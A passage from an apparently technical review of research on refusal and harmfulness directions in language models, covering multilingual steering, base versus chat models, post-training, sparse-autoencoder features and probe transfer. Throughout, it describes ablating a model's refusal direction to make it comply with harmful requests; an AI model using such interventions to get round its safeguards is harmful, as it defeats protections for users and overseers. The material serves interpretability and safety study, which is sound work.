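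Models could still respond differently to harmful prompts written locally than to translated ones. Aziz and colleagues also tested IndoSafety, a set of prompts in Indonesian and related languages that includes local religious, political and regional subjects. Their classifier missed only about 3% of the harmful prompts on region-specific subjects. But after the researchers added the harmfulness direction, Qwen answered 39.4% of these prompts and Llama 49.8%, compared with 8.2% for Gemma. The low miss rate may be misleading, because the harmless prompts came from another dataset, so the test didn't measure whether the classifier would also flag harmless questions about the same subjects. The failures after steering are more informative, because they occurred in the two models where adding the direction had also fallen short in low-resource languages.

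### Requests the model doesn't understand

A model may also answer a harmful request because it hasn't understood the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English, but 10.0 to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. A reply that misunderstands the request may count as compliance if the judge checks for refusals, or as safe if it checks for harmful help.

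Native speakers who read the replies for Oppong and colleagues found many such cases. Qwen mistook one Twi prompt for Wolof and answered in French, and Mistral replied to Amharic prompts with strings that weren't real words. The paper presents Mistral's reply to a Swahili request for a buyer of stolen goods as proof that the model understood and complied, but according to the note printed with that example, Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the rewritten one.

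Ifebi and colleagues excluded the few replies that were very short, corrupted or in the wrong language. A fluent reply to a different question would pass this filter. Qwen also refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones, possibly because it couldn't understand many of them.

If a model understands a request poorly, its harm signal would also be weaker, which would look like an upstream failure specific to safety. To help distinguish these causes, researchers could ask the model to translate each request into English and compare refusal rates only on the requests it translates correctly.

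## The chat model's direction in base models

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so researchers can look for the chat model's refusal direction in the base model's activations. If the direction is already there, safety training may have repurposed it rather than created it.

### Activations on bare instructions

Arditi and colleagues ran four pairs of base and chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the refusal direction of that pair's chat model. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both base and chat models. They conclude that the direction exists before safety training, and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

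The result shows that a base model separates the two sets of instructions along the chat model's direction, but not that it uses this direction to refuse. Arditi and colleagues gave the base models each instruction followed only by a line break, and read the activations at that line break. Nothing in the text suggested that an assistant would reply. A base model given a bare question will often continue with another question, so the models were probably not about to refuse when the activations were read.

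The chat models received the part of the template that comes before the instruction, but for them too the line break came directly after it. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction mainly reflect harm, while refusal forms over the template tokens that follow. Suppose again that the chat model's direction is $u + v$, where $u$ comes from harm and $v$ from the decision to refuse. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, and harmful instructions shift a base model's activations by $u$ alone, the cosine between that shift and the chat direction is

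$$\frac{u \cdot (u+v)}{|u|\,|u+v|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71$$

A base model with no tendency to refuse could therefore still align well with the refusal direction. Topic differences between the two sets could increase this alignment.

### Three base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models often refuse harmful requests if the prompt sets up a conversation in which an assistant speaks next. This contradicts Arditi and colleagues, who write that base models do not refuse such requests. Kissane and colleagues tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, along with the chat model trained from each (Vicuna, in LLaMA's case).

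On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of each reply, which probably missed some refusals by base models, whose wording is less predictable.

Base models have had no training on how to conduct a chat, so the researchers had to find a prompt format that worked for each one:

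- Qwen's base model coped with the chat version's template as it was.
- Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the official template. The researchers changed the name of the replying speaker from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the speakers' names.
- For LLaMA, they labelled the speakers "USER" and "ASSISTANT". They left out Vicuna's system prompt, an introductory text that describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, because it might have hinted at how to behave.

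### Moving the direction into the base model

Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to fit a direction in each base model and each chat model. They then steered the base models with each direction, and ablated each one.

In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and it also made them refuse harmless ones. Removing it eliminated most of their refusals. The base models' own directions had similar effects and produced only slightly different replies. The researchers infer that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that these base models already have. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests the opposite transfer, from base model to chat model.

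The ablation result is much stronger evidence than similar activations, because it shows that refusals in the base model depend on the chat model's direction. However, base models easily drift off topic, and a reply that rambles or repeats the request would count as a success for the ablation because it does not start with a refusal phrase. The researchers read some of the replies as a check, but their refusal rates do not distinguish answers from rambling.

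Transfer was weaker in LLaMA. Adding the chat direction still made the base model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but removing it hardly changed the refusal rate. Removing the base model's own direction didn't lower it either. Removing Vicuna's own direction did stop Vicuna's refusals.

LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's included long moral explanations. Steering LLaMA with its own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", which are refusals on the grounds that the model doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

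One possible reason why LLaMA's own direction failed is that the model refused only about half of the harmful requests. The researchers chose the instructions for the fit by whether they were harmful, not by whether the model refused them. If a model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful instructions and none of the harmless ones, the difference in means is

$$u + p\,v$$

If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, the direction's cosine with the refusal part $v$ is $p/\sqrt{1+p^2}$, where $p$ is the fraction of harmful instructions the model refuses. The cosine is 0.71 for a model that refuses all of them, but only 0.45 for one that refuses half. Removing the direction in the second case would mostly remove harm and leave most of the refusal part in place.

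This can't explain why Vicuna's direction also failed in LLaMA, since Vicuna refuses far more consistently. Kissane and colleagues suggest that refusal in LLaMA might not depend on a single direction. They also point out that LLaMA's replies were often poor and sometimes just repeated the instruction. The direction could therefore have transferred poorly because LLaMA is less capable, rather than because it refuses in a different way.

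### Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its replies online, including refusals. A base model trained on later web pages may have learned to refuse by imitating these replies. Readers of the study objected on similar grounds that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are not base models in the traditional sense.

Some documentary evidence comes from Alibaba's technical report on Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, which describes pretraining data that included text written by earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions being followed. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. One reader suggested that such filtering could encourage refusals because it removes examples of people complying with harmful requests.

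If the objection is right, the successful transfer in Qwen and Gemma is less surprising. The base model and the chat model would both have learned from examples of assistants refusing, so their agreement would be little evidence of whether refusal can arise from ordinary text.

Kissane and colleagues accepted that the data behind these two models are poorly documented. In reply, they pointed mainly to LLaMA, whose web data all predate ChatGPT. Its other sources, such as books and code, make up less than a tenth of its training data and probably contain few chatbot refusals. LLaMA nevertheless refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues also acknowledged Qi and colleagues' independent finding that the base version of Llama 2 7B refuses, although its data end in September 2022.

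One of the researchers then tested Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" and gave no other introduction.

These replies are good evidence that a base model can learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts. They are weaker evidence that base and chat models share a refusal direction, because the best evidence for a shared direction comes from the two models whose data are in doubt. In LLaMA, the only model with older data in the transfer experiment, the chat direction failed the ablation test.

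Later work adds to the doubts about Qwen. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted the weights that models most rely on to produce harmful answers. In chat models, this greatly reduced harmful answers with little damage to other abilities, while in base models it was harder to reduce harmful answers without damaging other abilities. Qwen's base models were a partial exception, and they also refused some requests. Orgad and colleagues suspect that these models had already undergone some safety training. They infer this from the models' behaviour, though, and LLaMA and Pythia show that a base model can refuse for other reasons.

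Developers can also put refusals into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. A base model trained on this material learns from much the same examples as a chat model, so finding the same direction in both would not be evidence that refusal developed without safety training.

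### The same model with a different introduction

Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels, but 100% when it began with Vicuna's system prompt. That system prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention harm or refusal.

A base model has no single refusal rate because it continues a text, and the likely continuation depends on who seems to be speaking. One reader of the study remarked that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant.

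Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's replies sound like an assistant that refuses 95% of harmful requests, and that the rest are other kinds of text, of which 2% are refusals. The overall refusal rate is then

$$0.95\,q + 0.02\,(1-q)$$

Rates of 13%, 48%, and 90% require $q \approx 0.12$, $0.49$, and $0.95$, respectively. The assistant behaves identically in all three cases, and only the chance that it speaks differs. Some or all of the gap between 48% and 90% in the three pairs could therefore come from making the assistant the usual speaker, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the ability to refuse comes from chat training.

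Steering results are ambiguous for the same reason. Adding the chat direction to a base model might make it treat a request as one to refuse, or might only make the next speaker sound more like a cautious assistant. Comparing the direction's effect under several introductions, including one with a speaker who isn't an assistant, would help separate these possibilities.

Many of Pythia's replies under the system prompt were incompetent refusals, so its 100% refusal rate on harmful requests may have little to do with harm. Its refusal rate on harmless requests under the same prompt would show whether it was refusing everything. One of the researchers later suggested that base models refuse so often because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common on the internet. This would also explain LLaMA's incompetent refusals, but not why the three base models in the main experiment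 refused harmful requests sixteen times as often as harmless ones.

The choice of prompt also determines how informative an ablation can be. With plain labels, removing a direction from Pythia could lower its refusal rate by at most 13 percentage points. The system prompt would produce far more refusals to remove, but many might be incompetent refusals, which a direction fitted on harm may not control.

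### A base model with published training data

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of OLMo 3 7B, whose training data are public. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, the model refused 56.3% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 5.5% of its safe ones. Because the two kinds of prompt are similarly worded, this difference is better evidence of selective refusal than the gap in refusal rates between JailbreakBench prompts and everyday instructions.

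The researchers also fixed the first words of the reply and let the model continue. The last column gives the share of unsafe prompts that received a harmful reply.

| Start of the reply | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Okay" on the same line | 38.2% | 9.2% | 42.5% |
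| "Okay" in a new paragraph | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

Once a response began with "I'm sorry", the model refused nearly every request, safe or not. So when it refuses selectively with an apology, it must mostly distinguish harmful requests from safe ones before the apology begins. Researchers usually read the refusal direction in chat models at that point, so it would be a sensible place to look for one in OLMo's base model.

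"Okay" in a new paragraph works differently. The model usually reasoned about the request before refusing or answering, so it could distinguish unsafe requests after the reply had begun. The researchers link this to a late stage of OLMo's pretraining, in which 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". The effect on refusal didn't carry over to two Qwen 3 base models, which refused unsafe prompts less often with the same opening.

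OLMo's pretraining data is public, but OLMo can't be assumed to be a clean base model, because the data seems to include chatbot text. From its pretraining sources, the researchers collected 1,800 documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some of these may be ordinary apologies, but "As an AI" is typical of chatbots. When the researchers made OLMo begin its replies with "I'm sorry", its activations moved closer to its activations on these documents.

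This similarity doesn't prove that the documents taught OLMo to refuse. For reasoning, Wang, Dravid and colleagues also changed the data, replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the late stage of pretraining and training the model again. When they made its replies to maths problems begin with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of them, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text.

A similar experiment could test the contamination objection directly. Researchers could remove the chatbot refusals from OLMo's data, train a new base model, and check whether it still refuses and whether the chat model's direction still controls its refusals. Removing the refusals only from the late stage of pretraining might not be enough. "Okay" still led to good reasoning after the researchers had removed it from that stage, probably because the model had learned the association earlier.

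## How post-training changes the direction

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimization, it learns to favour the better of two replies. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that pass a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Any of these steps could create a refusal direction, or strengthen or rotate one that the base model already had.

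Kissane and colleagues found that a chat model's direction can control refusal in its base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, by Du, Li and colleagues, tests whether a direction found using only the base model also works in the chat model, with truthfulness as a comparison.

### Truthfulness and refusal in three versions of Llama

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model, Meta's chat model, and a version that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone. Meta trained its chat model separately from that base, although Du and colleagues treat the supervised version as an intermediate stage between the base and chat models.

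To find the truthfulness direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, such as "Paris is in France." The directions were very similar in all three versions. A classifier built from the base model's direction was 81 to 99% accurate on the chat model's activations across six sets of statements, and never more than 2.3 percentage points worse than one built from the chat model's own direction. The base model's direction was also about as good as the chat model's own at switching the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

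For refusal, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They describe the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the two trained versions as very low. They then removed each direction while the models processed 100 harmful requests and added it for 100 harmless ones.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
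|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | base | 17% | 59% |
| Supervised | no intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Supervised | supervised | 79% | 100% |
| Supervised | base | 99% | 85% |
| Chat | no intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat | chat | 1% | 100% |
| Chat | supervised | 36% | 98% |
| Chat | base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect in the chat model, and Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. However, removing the base direction from the base model only lowered refusals from 21% to 17%, which could be chance with 100 prompts. If the direction doesn't control refusals in the base model, its failure in the chat model is weak evidence about whether it transfers.

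Removing the supervised model's direction stopped far more refusals in Meta's chat model than in the supervised model itself. Since the direction has a strong effect in the chat model, the supervised model must have some other way to refuse. The direction transferred even though different organizations trained the two models. Their common starting point may have led both to similar directions, or the two sets of training data may have contained similar refusals.

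Contrary to the general pattern, adding the base direction made the supervised model refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the base model refused with the same direction. The researchers suggest that the supervised model refuses more readily and that preference optimization reduced this tendency in the chat model. But the chat model wasn't trained from the supervised one, so other differences between the two organizations' training could also explain the result.

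### Two more pairs, and where the directions come from

Du and colleagues repeated the test on two of the pairs that Kissane and colleagues had studied.

| Chat model tested | Harmful refused: unsteered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless refused: unsteered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
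| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |

They take both pairs as confirmation, but the ablation result for Qwen is evidence against their claim. Removing the base direction cut refusals by 72 percentage points, compared with 81 for the chat model's own direction. Qwen's base model probably saw text from earlier chat models during pretraining, so it may already have learned to refuse in much the same way.

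Gemma is the best evidence that a base model's refusal direction can fail in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's base direction does control refusals in the base model. The directions for Gemma's base and chat models also came from the same layer and from the last token of the prompt.

That isn't true of Llama, where the directions came from the same layer but different tokens. The chat direction came from the last template token, and the base direction from the fourth-last token. The base model's template adds only a short label for the assistant after the request, so its fourth-last token lies at or close to the end of the user's text. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there mainly reflect harm, and that the harmfulness and refusal directions can be nearly perpendicular even within one chat model. The cosine between Llama's base and chat directions could therefore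 be low partly because it compares a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction, which would give a low value even if training had changed nothing.

The test for truthfulness was easier than the one for refusal because all the models received the same statements without a chat template, whereas each model received the harmful requests in its own template.

### Why transfer can work in one direction only

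In Gemma, the chat direction controls refusals in the base model, but the base direction does not control them in the chat model. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen even if refusal has the same direction in both models.

Suppose both models represent harm along the first coordinate and refusal along the second. Harmless requests lie at (0, 0). The base model refuses 21% of harmful requests, which lie at (1, 1), and answers the rest, which lie at (1, 0). Post-training makes the model refuse every harmful request and makes the second coordinate of a refused request five times as large, so harmful requests lie at (1, 5) in the chat model. Each model refuses when the second coordinate exceeds half its usual value for a refusal, which is 0.5 in the base model and 2.5 in the chat model.

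The difference in means is then (1, 0.21) for the base model and (1, 5) for the chat model. The base vector is mostly harm and the chat vector is mostly refusal, and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0.21 \cdot 5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.21^2}\,\sqrt{1 + 5^2}} \approx 0.39$$

| Intervention | New position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chat direction from refused requests in the base model | (0.77, −0.15) | the base model answers |
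| Remove the base direction from harmful requests in the chat model | (−0.96, 4.59) | the chat model still refuses |
| Add the chat direction to harmless requests in the base model | (1, 5) | the base model refuses |
| Add the base direction to harmless requests in the chat model | (1, 0.21) | the chat model still answers |

The chat direction transfers completely and the base direction doesn't transfer at all, although the two models share the second coordinate and only the proportions of harm and refusal have changed. Failed transfer from the base model therefore doesn't establish that training moved refusal to a new direction, because a model that seldom refuses may give a poor estimate of the existing direction.

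A better estimate would use only harmful requests, subtracting those the base model answers from those it refuses. In the example, this gives (0, 1), which is exactly the refusal coordinate. At a refusal rate of 21%, though, the base model would refuse only about 27 of the 128 harmful requests, and the refused and answered requests could still differ in topic or wording.

The same paper reports the opposite asymmetry for factual knowledge. When the researchers copied activations for true statements from a base model into a chat model that was reading a false version, the chat model nearly always changed its answer as expected. Copying from chat to base often failed. The researchers infer that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model cannot use. For refusal, however, the base model can apparently use what the chat model adds, at least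 in Gemma and Qwen.

### Five checkpoints from one training run

Labunets avoided the problem of sibling models by following OLMo 2 1B through its published checkpoints: the base model, the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and a first round of reinforcement learning, and the final chat model. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed the difference in means between 60 harmful requests and a set of harmless ones at every layer.

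The base model refused few of the harmful requests, and removing its direction barely changed how often it refused. All four later checkpoints refused nearly all of the requests. In this model, a direction that controls refusal appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and the later training steps mostly preserved it. The directions stayed closely aligned with the final model's across the layers, and their lengths changed little.

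The result for the base checkpoint is weaker than those for the later ones. As with Qwen in Tajik, there are few refusals for ablation to remove, so adding the direction would be a fairer test. The refusal rate might also depend on how the prompt introduced the conversation, since the base version of the larger OLMo 3 7B refused more than half of unsafe requests in a labelled dialogue. Labunets acknowledges that the base model may have a refusal mechanism that the difference in means doesn't find. The checkpoints differ in training data as well as training method, so the comparison can't establish that supervised fine-tuning itself creates the direction.

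Removing the direction had considerably less effect after supervised fine-tuning than at the later checkpoints, even though the directions were nearly parallel. Removal also had less effect on the supervised version of Llama. Later training may therefore make refusal depend more on the direction without changing its orientation much. This evidence comes from only two models, and the Llama model with later training belongs to a different branch of the family.

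A model's refusal rate can change even when its refusal direction is stable. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained several versions of OLMo 2 1B that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, a version that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety-related text refused about equally often. Identical preference optimization then lowered the average refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web-text version and 24 in the safety-text version. The preference data was a general collection about helpful replies, which may be why refusals fell much more than in the released OLMo models. Lu and colleagues measured only behaviour, so the direction might have shortened, turned or lost its influence on later layers. The two versions evidently had internal differences that affected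 further training, even though their refusal rates had been about the same.

### What stable rank measures

A difference in means summarizes many prompts, which may not all move the activations the same way. To find out, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation of each harmful prompt. The average of these displacements is the refusal direction. Their stable rank, again the total squared length divided by the part along the strongest axis, measures how concentrated they are along one axis.

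In OLMo, sets of 60 harmful prompts had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. Most of the difference between the harmful prompts and the harmless average therefore lies along very few axes.

This doesn't count the mechanisms behind refusal, because the displacements include their common average. Suppose the average displacement has a squared length of 16, and that individual prompts scatter around it in many directions with a mean squared distance of 16. The stable rank is then about

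$$\frac{16 + 16}{16} = 2$$

Doubling the length of the average displacement while the scatter among prompts stays the same lowers the stable rank to (64 + 16)/64 = 1.25. A small perpendicular component could also control refusal while barely changing the stable rank, so a value near 1 is compatible with the several refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Labunets likewise cautions that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly a layer influences refusal.

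### Does uniform wording produce a single direction?

Chat models learn to refuse from examples that mostly begin alike. Labunets proposes that these repeated openings push the activations for all kinds of harmful request in one direction during training. One test of this idea measured how the activations for harmful prompts changed after a single small training step. The step moved them towards the refused side when the target reply was a refusal, and the opposite way when it was a compliant reply or a string of random English words. In a middle layer, the strongest axis of these changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven sets of prompts.

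The agreement is substantial but partial, and it has a simpler explanation. Labunets took these steps in the finished chat model, which already had a refusal direction. A small step towards saying "I'm sorry" would naturally use that direction, however it first arose.

The fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier is more direct. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words in roughly equal numbers. The stable rank of the first-word targets alone is 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13, respectively. Labunets trained a separate copy of the OLMo chat model on each set until it refused about 60% of the questions. The stable rank of the resulting displacements rose with the number of first words, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The questions and refusal rates were practically the same, so the wording of the refusals probably caused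 the increase.

Labunets also found higher stable ranks without fine-tuning, by selecting harmful prompts whose refusals in the dataset began in more varied ways. That comparison is less convincing because prompts that get different refusals may also differ more in subject or form, which would itself spread out their activations.

Uniform wording therefore probably makes refusal more one-dimensional, but it seems less likely to produce the whole effect. Wang and colleagues found that one direction controls refusals in German, Thai and English, even though these begin with different words. The models could have learned to refuse mostly from English examples and extended the behaviour to other languages through shared representations of meaning, but then the shared direction would be due in large part to the meaning of the request.

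The chemistry experiment also began with a model that could already refuse. Researchers could instead use varied examples to teach a base model its first refusals, then check whether fraud and hate speech still ended up with nearly the same direction. That would test the connection between wording and shared refusals across categories, which a stable rank from chemistry questions cannot test.

### Existing features with new triggers

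Even if supervised training assembles the refusal direction, its components may come from the base model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for these components using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents, trained only on activations from the base model of Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers ran the base model and the chat model on harmful and harmless instructions and used the same dictionary to describe both models' activations. For each model, they ranked the latents by how much more active each was on the harmful instructions than on the harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared on both lists. They then combined the latents from each list to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

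| Number of latents combined | Cosine with the refusal direction, latents ranked in the chat model | Cosine with the refusal direction, latents ranked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

For comparison, the best combination of 64 random directions would reach a cosine of about 0.17 in Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. Both lists reach a higher cosine than that, and the chat model's list reaches the highest.

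The two lists differed more in their effects under intervention. Removing the combination of 64 latents ranked in the chat model left only about 10% of replies to harmful requests safe, about the same as removing the refusal direction itself. With latents ranked in the base model, about 70% remained safe. Adding the chat-ranked combination made the chat model refuse roughly half of harmless requests, while adding the base-ranked combination made it refuse fewer than 5%.

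Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*. In their account, training makes features already in the base model respond to harmful instructions, which largely did not activate them before, so it does not need to create new features for refusal. This both specifies and changes the claim by Arditi and colleagues that safety training repurposes an existing direction. The base model has the individual features, but the combination that controls refusal does not seem to be active there on harmful requests.

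There are two reasons for caution. First, the base model received bare instructions, and the researchers read its activations at the line break after them, whereas the chat model received its full template. The format may therefore account for some of the difference between the two lists, and running the chat model on bare instructions would show how much. Second, the combination of 64 latents leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and new features could make up part of the remainder. The intervention worked without them, but that doesn't prove they are absent, because several directions can control refusal in the same model. Galichin and colleagues also discuss other studies that found features specific to chat models, including some for apologies.

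The dictionary also transferred well outside refusal. In the Gemma and Llama models the researchers tested, dictionaries from base models left about 7 to 8% more of the variation unexplained in chat models processing conversations than in base models processing web text. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which the researchers attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. Qwen was also the pair in which Du and colleagues' base direction stopped most of the chat model's refusals.

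### A harm probe that outlasts a rotation

Developers also make new models by distillation, in which a base model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, asked whether a harm detector fitted on a base model still works after distillation. The distilled models had learned from 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For each of four base models, Tsatsos also tested the developer's own chat model.

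The detectors were linear probes, classifiers that weight the numbers in an activation and add them up. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, and always tested them on types of prompt left out of training.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Rotation in the distilled model | Change on the chat model | Rotation in the chat model |
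|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The probes lost almost nothing, although the uncertainty intervals allow a loss of about 0.03 to 0.05 on the two smaller distilled models.

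Tsatsos measured the rotation by computing the difference in mean activations between unsafe and safe prompts in each model, at the same layer and on the same text, and taking the angle between the two vectors. A few coordinates in the residual stream have very large values and can dominate this angle, so Tsatsos first divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without this step, the cosine for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used.

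A rotation of 35 degrees sounds damaging, but it should cost a probe little. If the two classes scatter equally in all directions, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. With $\Phi$ again as the standard normal distribution function, its AUROC becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}})\right)$$

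A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930. A rotation of 35.1° would reduce this to 0.886, but the transferred probe reached 0.897. The distilled models kept 88 to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82 to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may be in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

The rotation wasn't specific to harm either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation generally rotated them by similar amounts. Reinforcement learning seems to rotate directions much less. In a preliminary run, models trained from the four base models by reinforcement learning alone had harm directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 to the originals. This fits the finding that OLMo's refusal direction stayed stable after its supervised stage.

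XSTest's labels record whether a well-behaved model *should* refuse, and Tsatsos collected no replies and made no interventions, so the study did not test whether the models actually refuse. All the models also received the prompts as plain text, without a chat template, so the activations came from the prompt itself. The probes therefore track harmfulness and, in part, the appearance of harmfulness. On a separate set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that only sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%. Their AUROC on this set changed by no more than 0.042, so distillation affected how well the threshold worked more than how well the probes ranked prompts.

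Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version appear in both this study and the one by Du and colleagues. The two models' harm directions are 24 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.91, while the cosine between their refusal directions is very low. Both studies use the same weights, so the difference between these cosines must come from the prompts, the templates, the scaling of the coordinates and the tokens where the activations were read. At the end of a plain request, the chat model still represents harm much as its base model does. The large change appears only when the request is in each model's own template, where the chat model has learned to refuse and the base model mostly has not.

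## Predicting refusal on categories, languages and models not seen in fitting

If a refusal direction is universal, a direction fitted on some types of prompt should predict whether the model refuses other types. A good test, like Tsatsos's on distilled models, uses types of prompt left out of the fitting, because a careless choice of test prompts can make predictions seem to transfer much better than they do.

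### Leaving out a whole category

In leave-one-category-out testing, a researcher fits the direction on every category of harmful request except one, scores prompts from the missing category, and repeats this for each category in turn. If $f_{-k}$ is the direction fitted without category $C_k$, the test gives one score per category:

$$A_k = \text{AUROC}(f_{-k},\, C_k)$$

The lowest score is often more informative than the average, since a universal direction shouldn't fail on any category. The harmless test prompts must also be new, and the researcher must choose the layer and token without using the held-out category. If the prompts are translated, the test should use requests that weren't used for fitting in any language. Otherwise, a direction fitted on English requests is tested on the same requests in Thai.

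A random split, the more common method, sets aside perhaps a fifth of all prompts for testing. Every category then appears in both the fitting and test prompts, so a direction can score well by tracking each category's vocabulary or format.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect by holding out whole datasets instead of categories. Its 18 datasets contain 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user). A linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap between these two scores was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

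An invented example gives almost the same two figures. Suppose there are ten groups of harmful prompts. Harm moves all of them by 2.7 along one shared axis, and each group's style moves it by 8.1 along an axis of its own. Harmless prompts stay at zero, and activations scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The difference in means over all ten groups is 2.7 on the shared axis and 0.81 on each style axis. With $\Phi$ again as the standard normal distribution function, its AUROC on new prompts from the same groups is

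$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2.7^2 + 10 \times 0.81^2}{2}}\right) \approx 0.996$$

A direction fitted on nine groups has no component along the tenth group's style axis, so only its component along the shared axis helps predict refusal in that group. Its components along the other nine style axes add noise, and the AUROC on the tenth group falls to $\Phi(1.35) \approx 0.91$.

Fomin identified a prompt's dataset from SAE latents of real activations with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the 17 test datasets (counted after merging two) had only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognizing the dataset was enough to classify those prompts. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both.

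Fomin pooled the scores from all held-out datasets to compute one AUROC. Each score came from a classifier trained on slightly different data, and differences in scale between these classifiers could lower the pooled AUROC. *Latent Undertow* (2026) avoids this by computing a separate AUROC for each held-out dataset that contains both kinds of prompt. Its best probe for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data, so differences in scale probably explain little of the drop. Accuracy varied much more between held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points, than between random splits, where it was about one point.

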